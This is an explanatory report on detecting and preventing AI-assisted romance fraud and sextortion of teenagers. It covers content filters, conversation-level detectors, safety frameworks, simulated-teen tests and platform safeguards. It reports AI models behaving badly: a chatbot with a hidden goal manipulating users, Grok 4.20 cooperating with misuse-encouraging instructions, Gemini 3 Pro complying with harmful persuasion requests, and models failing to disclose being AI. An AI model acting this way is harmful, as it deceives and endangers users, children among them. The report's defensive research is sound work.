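A content filter is software that labels single messages as harmful or harmless. To test whether filters recognise romance-baiting, Gressel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate 250 conversations between an invented scammer and victim. Each covered seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers then ran three filters over every message and counted a conversation as flagged if the filter labelled any of its messages harmful. They did the same with two other kinds of scam and with ordinary chats.

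| Conversations flagged (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the three filters detected romance-baiting. OpenAI's filter flagged almost a fifth of the romance-baiting conversations, but all of its flags were mistakes. For example, it labelled an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. The other two filters raised few flags, which were also mistakes. Each conversation had 210 to 350 messages, so a filter that wrongly flags only one message in 1,300 would still flag about a fifth of the conversations.

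Llama Guard did well on tax scams because they are short and contain urgent threats. Romance-baiting messages are friendly and supportive. The harm lies in their sequence, as a stranger becomes close, then important, and then asks for money, so no single message reveals it. OpenAI's and Google's filters screen mainly for abusive language, which explains why they missed every kind of scam. A filter in the model might not catch the request for money either, because a senior scammer usually takes over at that point.

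The same reasoning suggests that a filter would detect a sextortion threat more easily than the friendly chat before it. This test included no such threats. By the time a threat appears, the victim has often already sent an image, and an offender can also write the threat without a model.

### Judging the whole conversation

Gressel and colleagues recommend whole-conversation detection, which means judging how an exchange develops over time. They suggest looking for patterns such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of money.

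In *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) built a system of this kind and compared it with three ordinary filters, including Qwen3Guard from 2025. They used 1,000 synthetic conversations, each with five messages from a user. In half of them the user wanted an AI's help to manipulate someone, and in the other half a possible victim wanted advice. Without a filter, the four models in this comparison gave harmful help in 41% of all conversations. ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard left that figure at about 40%, Llama Guard reduced it to 27%, and HRGuard reduced it to 2%.

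HRGuard scores the risk in each turn and adds the score to 85% of the running total. It stops the conversation when a turn scores at least 5 or the total reaches 6, and it stops immediately if it detects certain severe signs. If three turns in a row score 3, the total rises from 3 to 5.55 and then to 7.7, so HRGuard stops the conversation at the third turn even though no single turn scored 5 or more.

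However, the running total may have contributed little to the result. Versions that used only the score for each turn intervened about as often as the full system, which typically stepped in by the second turn. Most of the gain probably came from looking for signs of manipulation that general filters ignore, such as attempts to isolate someone from their friends. The manipulative users' requests also became more openly harmful over time, a pattern that a patient offender could avoid.

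The percentages also depend on the grader. A different AI grader found harmful help in only 9% of unfiltered conversations across the models it judged, but it also found a large reduction with HRGuard. The main results assume that the system is told whether the user is an attacker or a victim. When Tan and colleagues withheld this information for two of the models, HRGuard wrongly blocked between 5% and 8% of the victims.

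*Beyond Detection* (2026) tested whether language models could recognise a scam in progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of 240 scam conversations and raised one false alarm in 60 legitimate ones. GPT-4o raised 12 false alarms, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never intervened in a scam. A capable model can therefore detect much of what the older filters missed, at least in a test.

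Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of one false alarm in 60 legitimate conversations would still be too high for a large service. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 is a scam. Among a million conversations, a detector with the model's results would catch about 96 of the 100 scams and wrongly flag almost 17,000 legitimate conversations. Sixty legitimate conversations are too few to establish the true rate, but at this rate a company could not automatically close every account that the detector flagged.

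### Privacy and legitimate companionship

To judge how a friendship develops, a provider has to keep weeks of messages and analyse them together. These may include a teenager's account of a family quarrel or a health problem. The other person in the conversation may never have agreed to having their messages stored and analysed. Users of the AI-run dating apps, for example, could not have known that an AI company might be able to read their messages.

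An AI that poses as a human friend is hard to distinguish from a legitimate AI companion. Both remember personal details, express affection and have an invented past, and a companion's user may have asked for these traits. The main difference is whether the person knows they are talking to an AI, which the messages alone may not reveal.

An instruction to pass as human, the same few personas in thousands of chats and repeated requests for payment would together make a customer's account much more suspicious than affectionate language would. A provider could check for these signs before anyone reads a private conversation, which would reduce the intrusion. The checks would work best against large operations and could easily miss a single offender who is grooming one child.

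### Account monitoring, bans and shared warnings

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The total includes political influence campaigns and hacking as well as scams. The company bans the accounts and, in some cases, shares its findings with partners.

A banned offender can try to open another account or move to another company's model, so a ban probably achieves more when other companies receive a warning. The warning might describe how a group of offenders works, which could help a messaging service or a rival AI company find the group's other accounts. The number of networks disrupted doesn't measure how often banned offenders come back.

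Gressel and colleagues sent their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. They recommended better monitoring for scam patterns and ways for users to test whether a partner is an AI. Their paper mentions no reply from the companies. Some of these companies have since released models that more often disclose that they are AI when asked, but there is no evidence that the warning led to this change. The *RealityTest* results show that an instruction can still suppress disclosure.

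### What open-weight models put beyond reach

Most of these safeguards depend on the company that runs the model. When an offender downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, no provider can filter the messages, notice a pattern or close the account. The maker cannot recall the copies either. Only the model's training still offers some protection, and the offender can change that training.

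Models are also inconsistent about disclosing that they are AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports tests in which 16 open-weight models were asked about their knowledge and expertise. Under neutral instructions, they disclosed that they were AI in more than 99% of their answers. When given a professional role such as financial adviser, they did so in only 36%, though they were not told to deceive anyone.

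Stronger safeguards in commercial models can still be worthwhile, because running a model privately takes some skill and equipment, and many offenders use whatever is convenient. But medium-sized open models could already carry out simulated romance scams in the *Cheap Date?* study, so better commercial safeguards might push the more capable groups towards open models instead of stopping them. Protection against those groups has to come from the outside services they still need, such as social media accounts or ways to receive money.

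### Teenagers as users and as targets

AI companies have recently added many protections for teenagers, but these mostly cover teenagers who use the company's own chatbot. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI released in August 2026. According to OpenAI's rules for users under 18, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The teen version also reminds users to take breaks, warns them before they upload sensitive images and can notify a linked parent in some high-risk situations.

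OpenAI places teenagers in the teen version of ChatGPT if they state their age or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when the person is active, what they talk about and the age they gave. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

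The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but that age estimation did much worse. Fowler (2026) describes the same tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. According to Fowler, testers using adult accounts spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts that suggested they were teenagers, and eventually wrote that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

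Parental alerts were also unreliable. Testers received only four, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and none on new accounts, even after up to an hour of conversation about self-harm. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler reports failures well after that. The testers were adults playing teenagers, and a week may be too short for the age estimate to work, though a child in danger may need protection sooner.

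These protections don't apply when an offender's agent contacts a teenager on a messaging app. The offender holds the account with the AI company, so the software estimates the offender's age, and the victim's parents can't link to the account. A warning about uploading sensitive images to ChatGPT also doesn't help a teenager who sends a picture to a stranger in another app.

The ChatGPT test suggests one way to narrow this gap, because the chatbot detected a stated age that the account system failed to act on. A company could train its models to follow the rules for minors whenever the person in the conversation appears to be a child, whoever owns the account. This would not work if the victim never mentioned their age or if the offender used an open-weight model, but it could interrupt an agent that runs on a commercial service and is courting a 14-year-old.

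### Chatbots as a source of help

Some young people now turn to a chatbot after a sexual interaction online. Thorn surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 in 2025 and published the results in July 2026 in *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm*. Of them, 27% had experienced an online sexual interaction, a much broader category than sextortion. In that group, 15% had confided in an AI chatbot or companion or asked it for guidance, compared with 7% of those who had been bullied or made uncomfortable online.

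The 15% represents only about 40 children, so the true share could be several percentage points higher or lower. In the same survey, almost half of those who had told nobody said they were embarrassed and worried about being judged. Preteens had become as likely as teenagers to keep such an experience to themselves. In *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026), Thorn suggests that a chatbot may appeal to young people because it seems immediate, private and nonjudgmental, though the survey included no question about their reasons.

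A chatbot could be a useful first step for a child who would otherwise tell nobody. Thorn argues that chatbots should consistently give children details of offline services and help them reach human support. Tests involving teenagers' mental health problems suggest that chatbots do not always do this. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all missed signs of distress. According to Education Week (2025), chatbots responded well to short prompts with obvious warning signs but did worse in longer, more realistic conversations. A sextorted teenager may start with a vague question, such as whether someone can really find all their followers, and mention the threat only later.

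The launch of ChatGPT's teen version did not clearly improve the chatbot's answers. When clinical reviewers thought an answer should include a crisis service, the chatbot named a hotline in 33% of cases before the launch and 23% afterwards. However, it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch. The test prompts concerned mental health in general, so the results cover only part of what a victim of sextortion would need.

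A good answer to such a victim would first say that the blackmailer is to blame and that other people have got through the same thing. It would ask whether the teenager is safe and, if they mention suicide or seem unable to cope, direct them at once to a crisis line such as 988 or Childline. It would advise them not to send more images and, as NCMEC advises, to get help before deciding whether to pay. It would also suggest keeping the messages as evidence, and explain how to report the account and how to block the image with a service such as Report Remove.

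The right advice also depends on who is making the threat. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined chatbots' answers to people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants worried that following some of the advice could make the abuse worse. Blocking a stranger abroad carries little physical risk, but a former boyfriend at the same school might retaliate in person if he is blocked. Many victims know the offender offline, so a chatbot should ask about the relationship before giving advice.

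The chatbot should not ask to see the image, promise to keep the matter secret or try to become the teenager's only confidant. It can offer to help write the first message to a parent, a teacher or another trusted adult, since writing that message may be the hardest part for a teenager who is ashamed.

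## Evaluating the risk before a model is released

A company has to choose many of a model's safeguards before release, when there are no victims or misuse reports to learn from. For sextortion and romance fraud, it would need to know how much more an offender could achieve with the new model than without it.

Evaluations should compare a chatbot with a human offender. A chatbot that is more persuasive than a leaflet may be no more persuasive than an offender with a borrowed script. Many offenders already use AI to write their messages, so the risk a new model adds depends partly on how much better it is than a person using an older one.

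The test conversations should also last for days, because a short test would miss how a model's performance changes over time. A model might be convincing for ten minutes but contradict the life story it invented on the third day, or it might seem unremarkable at first and win trust through steady attention.

Experimenting on adolescents would be unethical, so a company has to infer the risk to them from studies of adults, simulated teenagers or the model's behaviour.

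### Manipulation in company safety frameworks

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would require stronger protection. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if doing so would probably cause additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is new.

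Before releasing a model that had reached the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its safeguards might include further safety training, monitoring, account moderation and identity checks. It would also protect the model's files against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. When it judges the remaining risk, it may consider whether a competitor's model already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards. That is a fair way to estimate how much harm one company adds, but if every company reasons like this, the least careful one determines how much risk the others accept.

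It is unclear whether crimes committed against one person at a time could count as harm at severe scale. For some other risks, such as biological weapons, Google DeepMind also has a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation. A model that helped offenders blackmail a few thousand teenagers might therefore not reach any threshold in this part of the framework.

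The company tests its models against the threshold with human volunteers. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 people either talked to a chatbot or read arguments on cards. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were well short of the "alert threshold", a warning level the company sets below the main one. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made it more effective.

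Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model also stayed below the alert threshold in August 2026. The company acknowledges that its tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

Reading cards is a poor substitute for talking to an offender, who can flatter a target and write again the next morning. The choice of comparison also affects the measured uplift. In the larger trials by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the chatbot had the least effect on health decisions, possibly because the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. Similarly, a chatbot would look more dangerous when compared with an untrained student than with a practised fraudster.

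Akbulut and colleagues did not test romance or companionship, which they list as subjects for later work. They also did not test how offenders might use a model as a writing tool. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google tests child safety separately. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash met its child-safety requirements for launch, but the model card does not describe those requirements.

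OpenAI, by contrast, included persuasion in its first framework but dropped it from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April. A capability now counts as a risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Romance fraud could fail the novelty requirement because people committed it long before AI, even if AI made it far more common.

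OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible dangers that it studies but does not yet track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

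Misuse investigations have an advantage over laboratory tests because they examine actual offenders. OpenAI's investigations have exposed several romance scams. But such investigations start only after offenders have begun to use a model, and they miss open-weight models. They can therefore supplement testing before release but can't replace it.

Anthropic also left persuasion out of the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, saying that the capability was not yet well enough understood. But companies may never understand it well if nothing obliges them to measure it. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so its position may have changed.

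### Tests with simulated victims

A company can have a second language model play the target instead of recruiting people. These tests are cheap and hurt nobody, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) judges manipulation by a word game. Grok had 15 turns to get another model to say a secret word without using the word itself. It won 8% of the games, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI calls the test "particularly simple" and concludes that Grok's persuasive abilities pose no significant risk. This is weak reassurance, because steering a small model towards a word has little in common with winning a person's trust.

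Another result in the same document is more relevant to fraud. When a customer's standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI attributes the increase to the model's improved ability to follow instructions. Whoever builds a conversational agent writes those instructions, so this improvement can help offenders as well as honest customers.

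Researchers can also measure whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried when the topic was clearly harmful, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google DeepMind had found Gemini 3 Pro to be below its manipulation threshold. That threshold depends on how much a model influences people, not on what it will attempt, so a company needs to measure both.

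Simulated people can distort the results. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation. Simulated people can also be unrealistically compliant, as they were in one of the fraud simulations used for the cost estimates.

### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, is the most detailed test with a simulated teenager. It examined how 18 chatbots respond to teenagers who ask for help with mental health, medication, relationships or an immediate danger. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which had 106 starting scenarios. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and another model graded the chatbots on 22 safety criteria.

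At certain points the researchers copied a conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager agreed in one copy and refused in the other. Any later difference in the chatbot's behaviour was probably due to the teenager's reply.

About half of the conversations included a "teen-aware" instruction. It gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, explain that it was not human, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence.

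| Failure rate | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |

The instruction reduced failures for every chatbot, but overall failure rates still ranged from 7.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Even with the instruction, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases and to self-harm in close to 75%.

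These percentages use a strict standard, under which a chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. They are therefore not the share of conversations that went wrong. Some responses that avoided failure were also only partly adequate. On emotional dependence, the share of partly adequate responses rose from 42% to 67% with the instruction, while the share of fully adequate ones rose only from about 4% to 18%.

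When the teenager refused outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it. Mock and colleagues also read the reasoning that some chatbots produce before they reply. Replies failed 66% of the time when the chatbot missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan everything the situation required, and 14% when it planned all the required steps. Some of this difference may exist because risks that are easy to identify are also easier to handle.

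SAFE-Teen tests advice on mental health and emotional dependence, not fraud. The test did not instruct the chatbots to deceive the teenager, so a good score does not show that a model would refuse an offender's instructions to groom a child. An offender would also leave out the protective instruction, so the 54% failure rate on emotional dependence without it is more relevant here than the 15% rate with it.

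The method could still be useful for studying grooming. Researchers could copy a conversation at the point where the simulated teenager mentions their age, hesitates, or wants to tell a parent, and check whether the model backs off. This test needs no sexual content, and a model that carries on has failed it, regardless of what a real teenager would have done next.

### From a simulated teenager to a real one

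A simulated teenager is much less useful for predicting whether a real one would give in. SAFE-Teen set in advance whether the simulated teenager would accept or refuse help, which is reasonable when the chatbot is being tested. A test of fraud has to measure the victim's decision, so the decision can't be set in advance. If a language model generates the decision instead, researchers learn only what the model predicts a teenager would do.

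The checks on realism were also limited. Four clinicians rated ten sample conversations to help choose the model that would play the teenager. They called the chosen model "very realistic" in seven of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No adolescents checked the replies, as Mock and colleagues acknowledge. A model can more easily sound like a teenager than make the decisions a teenager would make. Shame and fear are central to sextortion, but a simulated teenager has no classmates to face afterwards.

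Researchers could first test the method on adults by simulating the volunteers in the week-long trust trial and checking whether the simulation reproduces the AI's lead over the human partners. If it failed, they would have little reason to trust the method with children. If it succeeded, they could compare simulated and real teenagers on harmless questions, such as which style of chatbot they prefer, but nobody could check the method's predictions about blackmail.

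### A trial with adult volunteers

An ethical trial can measure something narrower, namely how much better an AI is than a person at winning an adult's trust and obtaining a small favour. The week-long trial came close to measuring this, but it was small, its human partners were inexperienced, and the AI and human partners asked for different favours.

In a better version, researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to one partner for a week. One group would chat with an AI that posed as a person, and another with a human. The human partners should be people who persuade for a living, such as fundraisers or salespeople, and should earn a bonus for success. A third group would chat with a human who used an AI writing tool, as many offenders do. Because each volunteer would have only one partner, every partner could make the same request without arousing suspicion.

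The request would have to be harmless, such as installing a safe app. The Google DeepMind trials show how to make a decision feel real without causing real losses. Participants believed they were giving up part of a bonus for a charity or an investment, but Akbulut and colleagues had invented both and told them so afterwards.

Volunteers should know from the start that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan, and the researchers should screen for distress and keep the chats platonic, as in the earlier trial. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. After a week of false friendship, volunteers should also be able to talk to a staff member and withdraw their data. The researchers should contact them again some weeks later.

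The trial could not show how anyone responds to a threat, or how adolescents respond to anything.

### How many volunteers the trial needs

The number of volunteers depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose that a share p of people comply with the AI and a share q comply with the human. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number needed in each group is then roughly

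n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The formula gives about 40 people per group for the week-long trial's 46% against 18%, and a slightly more exact version gives 42. For 20% against 15%, the formula gives about 900 per group. The second difference is less than a fifth of the first, and the formula squares the difference, so the trial has to be more than 20 times as large.

Dropouts further increase the number of participants needed. Counting the week-long trial's dropouts as refusals shrinks the gap between its groups to about 31% versus 13%. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 75 people per group.

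A trial large enough to detect the smaller difference would be expensive. If each of 900 volunteers chats for 15 minutes a day for a week, the human partners must provide almost 1,600 hours of conversation, unless they handle several chats at once. This may be one reason the largest persuasion trials use short conversations.

A small difference can still matter to an offender with cheap software. With only 42 people per group, a trial would detect a true difference between 20% and 15% less than a tenth of the time, so a company that ran such a trial and found no difference could not conclude that its model was harmless. To rule out an advantage of five percentage points, it would need roughly 900 people per group.

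### Which results should trigger which safeguards

A company should decide how it will respond to evaluation results before it sees them, since a bad result is easy to explain away shortly before a launch. None of the frameworks described above links a specific result on fraud or grooming to a specific safeguard. The following links would be reasonable.

| Result before release | Safeguard |
|---|---|
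| The model continues a romantic or secretive chat after a simulated user gives an age under 18 | More training, so that the rules for minors apply whoever holds the account, followed by a new test |
| A customer's instructions can make the model deny that it is an AI | Training in AI disclosure that such instructions cannot override |
| In the adult trial, the AI obtains favours at least as often as practised humans | Identity checks for customers who run human-like personas, and whole-conversation detection |
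| The AI does worse than humans but costs far less per conversation | Limits on how many long-running chats a new customer can automate, and monitoring for repeated personas |

The first two results concern the model's own behaviour, so a company can act on them without waiting for a trial with people. On that basis, the leading models in *RealityTest* already needed more training in AI disclosure.

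The last row covers a risk that a comparison of compliance rates alone would miss.

The developer of an open-weight model has to settle these questions before publishing the files. Its staff should also remove the safety training, as an offender might, and test the resulting version. If that version gains trust as well as a practised human does, the developer's remaining safeguard is to keep the files private and offer the model only through a service it can monitor.

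## Detection and barriers on platforms, devices and payment services

Social media, messaging and payment companies can act against an offender whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and even if the program runs on a private computer.

Few companies see the whole crime. *Periodic notice Report 3* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, covers complaints made in the second half of 2025. Complainants under 18 most often named TikTok as the place where the offender first contacted them, but they most often named Telegram, iMessage and Snapchat as the places where the offender threatened them. The company that could have blocked the first message may never learn that a threat followed. Since 2023, an industry programme called Lantern has closed part of this gap by letting companies warn one another about offenders' accounts.

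### Barriers to contact

In 2024, Instagram began moving users under 18 into "Teen Accounts", which by default accept messages only from people the teenager follows or is already connected to. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, warns users aged 13 to 17 when someone unfamiliar messages them and lets them block the sender. Both measures fail if the service has the wrong age for the child.

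Companies publish figures on how people use their safety tools, but not on how many crimes those tools prevent. Meta, which owns Instagram, said that in June 2025 teenagers blocked accounts a million times after seeing a safety notice and reported another million. Many of those accounts may have been harmless. In September 2025, researchers working with Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and judged 30 of them ineffective or discontinued. Meta disputed the findings. Neither Meta's figures nor the tests measured whether fewer teenagers faced sextortion.

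Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required some social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The rule covers Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat, among others, but not Discord, iMessage or WhatsApp. eSafety acknowledges that offenders can still reach 16- and 17-year-olds, and can reach younger children on messaging services or through accounts they hold despite the age check. Its complaint figures include only three weeks under the rule, so they can't show whether it reduced sextortion.

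Since January 2026, the gaming platform Roblox has required users to pass an age check, usually an estimate from a video selfie, before they can chat, and it then limits chat between age groups. These estimates can be off by a few years, so they are much better at keeping a 40-year-old away from children than at keeping out a 19-year-old. Some offenders are young. The student in Lagos who blackmailed the Canadian teenager was in his early twenties.

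Some of the clearest published figures on account verification come from Tinder, a dating app for adults, which in some places requires new users to take a video selfie to confirm that they are real and match their photos. Tinder said in October 2025 that this requirement had reduced users' exposure to suspected bad actors by 60% and reports of bad actors by 40%. These are the company's own figures, and some offenders may have moved to other apps. Still, requiring a live face for every account would seriously hinder an operation with thousands of AI personas. It would also raise the cost of each contact, which cuts profits most when conversations are short, as in financial sextortion.

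Hiding a teenager's list of friends can weaken a later threat, though it does not prevent contact. According to Cybertip.ca, Canada's hotline for reporting online child exploitation, offenders commonly try to frighten young people by sending them a screenshot of their contacts. Since late 2024, Instagram has hidden follower lists from accounts it suspects of sextortion. Hiding the lists from all strangers would offer more protection, because it would not depend on the platform recognising the offender first.

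### Classifiers that look for grooming

A classifier is software that learns from labelled examples to sort new material into categories. Much of the research on grooming classifiers goes back to a 2012 competition at PAN, a series of text-analysis workshops, where teams tried to find sexual predators in chat logs. The test data contained about 219,000 users, of whom 254 were predators. The winning system flagged 204 users, 200 of them correctly, and so found 79% of the predators.

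Detecting predators was easier in this task than it would be on a real platform. The predators were chatting with adult volunteers posing as children, while the other conversations came from unrelated public chat services, so a system could succeed partly by recognising differences between the sources. It could also analyse each complete conversation, whereas a platform needs to intervene before the child comes to harm.

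Roblox monitors live conversations with a system called Sentinel, whose code it released in August 2025. Sentinel measures whether each message is closer in meaning to a collection of harmless examples or to a collection of messages that broke child-safety rules. It follows the pattern across many of a user's messages, so one odd remark counts for little. Roblox said the system examined about six billion messages a day and contributed to about 1,200 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. That is roughly one report for every 900 million messages. Sentinel does find suspected offenders, but these figures don't measure how many it misses or how often it flags innocent users.

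Companies can also buy such tools. Thorn sells a text classifier that scores messages for signs of child abuse, including sextortion, so that staff can review the most suspicious ones. eSafety considers this kind of analysis well suited to financial sextortion because offenders often use the same phrases and scripts. eSafety asked seven large providers where they used such analysis.

| Service | Language analysis for sextortion, July to December 2025 |
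|---|---|
| Instagram, Facebook and Threads, apart from private messages | Yes, by default |
| Facebook Messenger and Instagram Direct | Only in public channels and community chats, and on messages that users reported |
| Snapchat | Only on material that users reported |
| Xbox and YouTube | Yes |
| Microsoft Teams | No |
| Google Meet, Chat and Messages | No |
| Discord | No |
| iMessage | No |

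Encryption does not explain all of these gaps, since Microsoft Teams does not use end-to-end encryption by default and parts of Discord and Snapchat do not use it either. Discord tried language analysis but ended the trial because the results were not accurate enough, which is a reason for caution about eSafety's view that the technology is ready to use. eSafety recorded which tools each company used, but not how many offenders they caught.

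### Detecting a scam as it develops

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector that keeps a running summary of a conversation instead of rereading all of it. One component writes the summary after the first three messages, noting who the sender claims to be and who they appear to be. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat seems high. Another component then decides whether the conversation is leading to a scam. Because the summary keeps earlier evidence, the detector can compare a request for money with a claim the sender made hundreds of messages before.

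The researchers first tested the system on 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters. It flagged all of them, half by the sixth message, although the typical conversation had 469 messages. But the collection contained no harmless conversations, so a system that flagged everything would have scored just as well. The replies to the fraudsters also came from the researcher who compiled the collection, not from a victim who believed them.

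A second test used 128 scam conversations and 150 harmless ones. The system caught 126 of the scams and wrongly flagged 4 of the harmless conversations. In 94 of the 126 cases, the part that follows the whole conversation caught the scam, rather than the part that checks single messages for suspicious links and contact details, which is good evidence that context helps.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. Most of the harmless conversations came from public collections of everyday dialogue, and none was longer than 32 messages, so they could not include two people slowly becoming close over several weeks, the case a detector is most likely to mistake for grooming. A warning by the sixth message could prevent most of the harm, but the detector would have to judge a stranger on very little evidence. The test covered eight kinds of scam, such as false job offers and false investments, but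 not sextortion or the grooming of minors.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare, as the tests of language models as scam detectors suggested. Accuracy here means both sensitivity, the share of abusive conversations the detector flags, and specificity, the share of harmless ones it leaves alone.

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is abusive, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million conversations, 100 are abusive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. If each alert takes five minutes to review, staff would spend almost nine hours reviewing alerts for each abusive conversation they find.

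The result depends heavily on which conversations the detector examines. A platform could first select conversations using signs that don't require reading messages, such as an adult's account sending requests to many unfamiliar teenagers in a day. Suppose this produces a group in which 1 conversation in 100 is abusive.

| Per million conversations | 1 in 10,000 abusive | 1 in 100 abusive |
|---|---|---|
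| Abusive conversations | 100 | 10,000 |
| Correct alerts | 95 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.9% | 49% |

The same detector is now correct about half the time. A platform would still miss abusive conversations outside the group, including those of a patient offender who contacts one child at a time.

Adnan and colleagues' detector would raise about 27,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. They tested it on only 150 such conversations, so the true number could plausibly be between about 10,000 and 67,000.

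With so many false alarms, a company could not safely close accounts or contact the police based on an alert alone. A private note suggesting caution does much less harm when it is wrong, though teenagers may start to ignore such notes if they appear too often.

### A second AI that advises the target

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested private notes of this kind in *LLM Wardens*. Each of 120 adults talked with an AI about four decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest. In two of the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose an investment that earned the broker a high fee. In half of the conditions, a second language model, the "warden", read the conversation and could privately warn the participant. It could not block anything, and the participant was free to ignore it.

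Participants made the choice the manipulative AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four situations. In the hiring decision, it was only 19 points and could have been due to chance.

The warden also made people more wary of honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. In the hiring task, the warden too often treated a fair discussion of two candidates as an attempt to steer the participant. A similar mistake about a new friend could lead a teenager to distrust someone sincere.

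The warden in this experiment was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. In separate simulations, in which language models also played the targets, manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. If a small model is enough, it might run on the teenager's own phone, so that nobody else has to read the messages. But Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well, so the simulated targets are only a rough guide to people.

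The experiment resembles the early part of a fraud more than a threat. The conversations lasted about ten turns, and participants knew they were talking to an AI and had no attachment to it. A teenager in love may dismiss a warning that someone with no stake in the conversation would accept. It is also unclear whether the advice helped most or a visible observer was enough to make people careful. Still, this is one of the few defences whose effect on people's decisions researchers have measured, and the effect was large. A trial with older teenagers could use the same harmless decisions.

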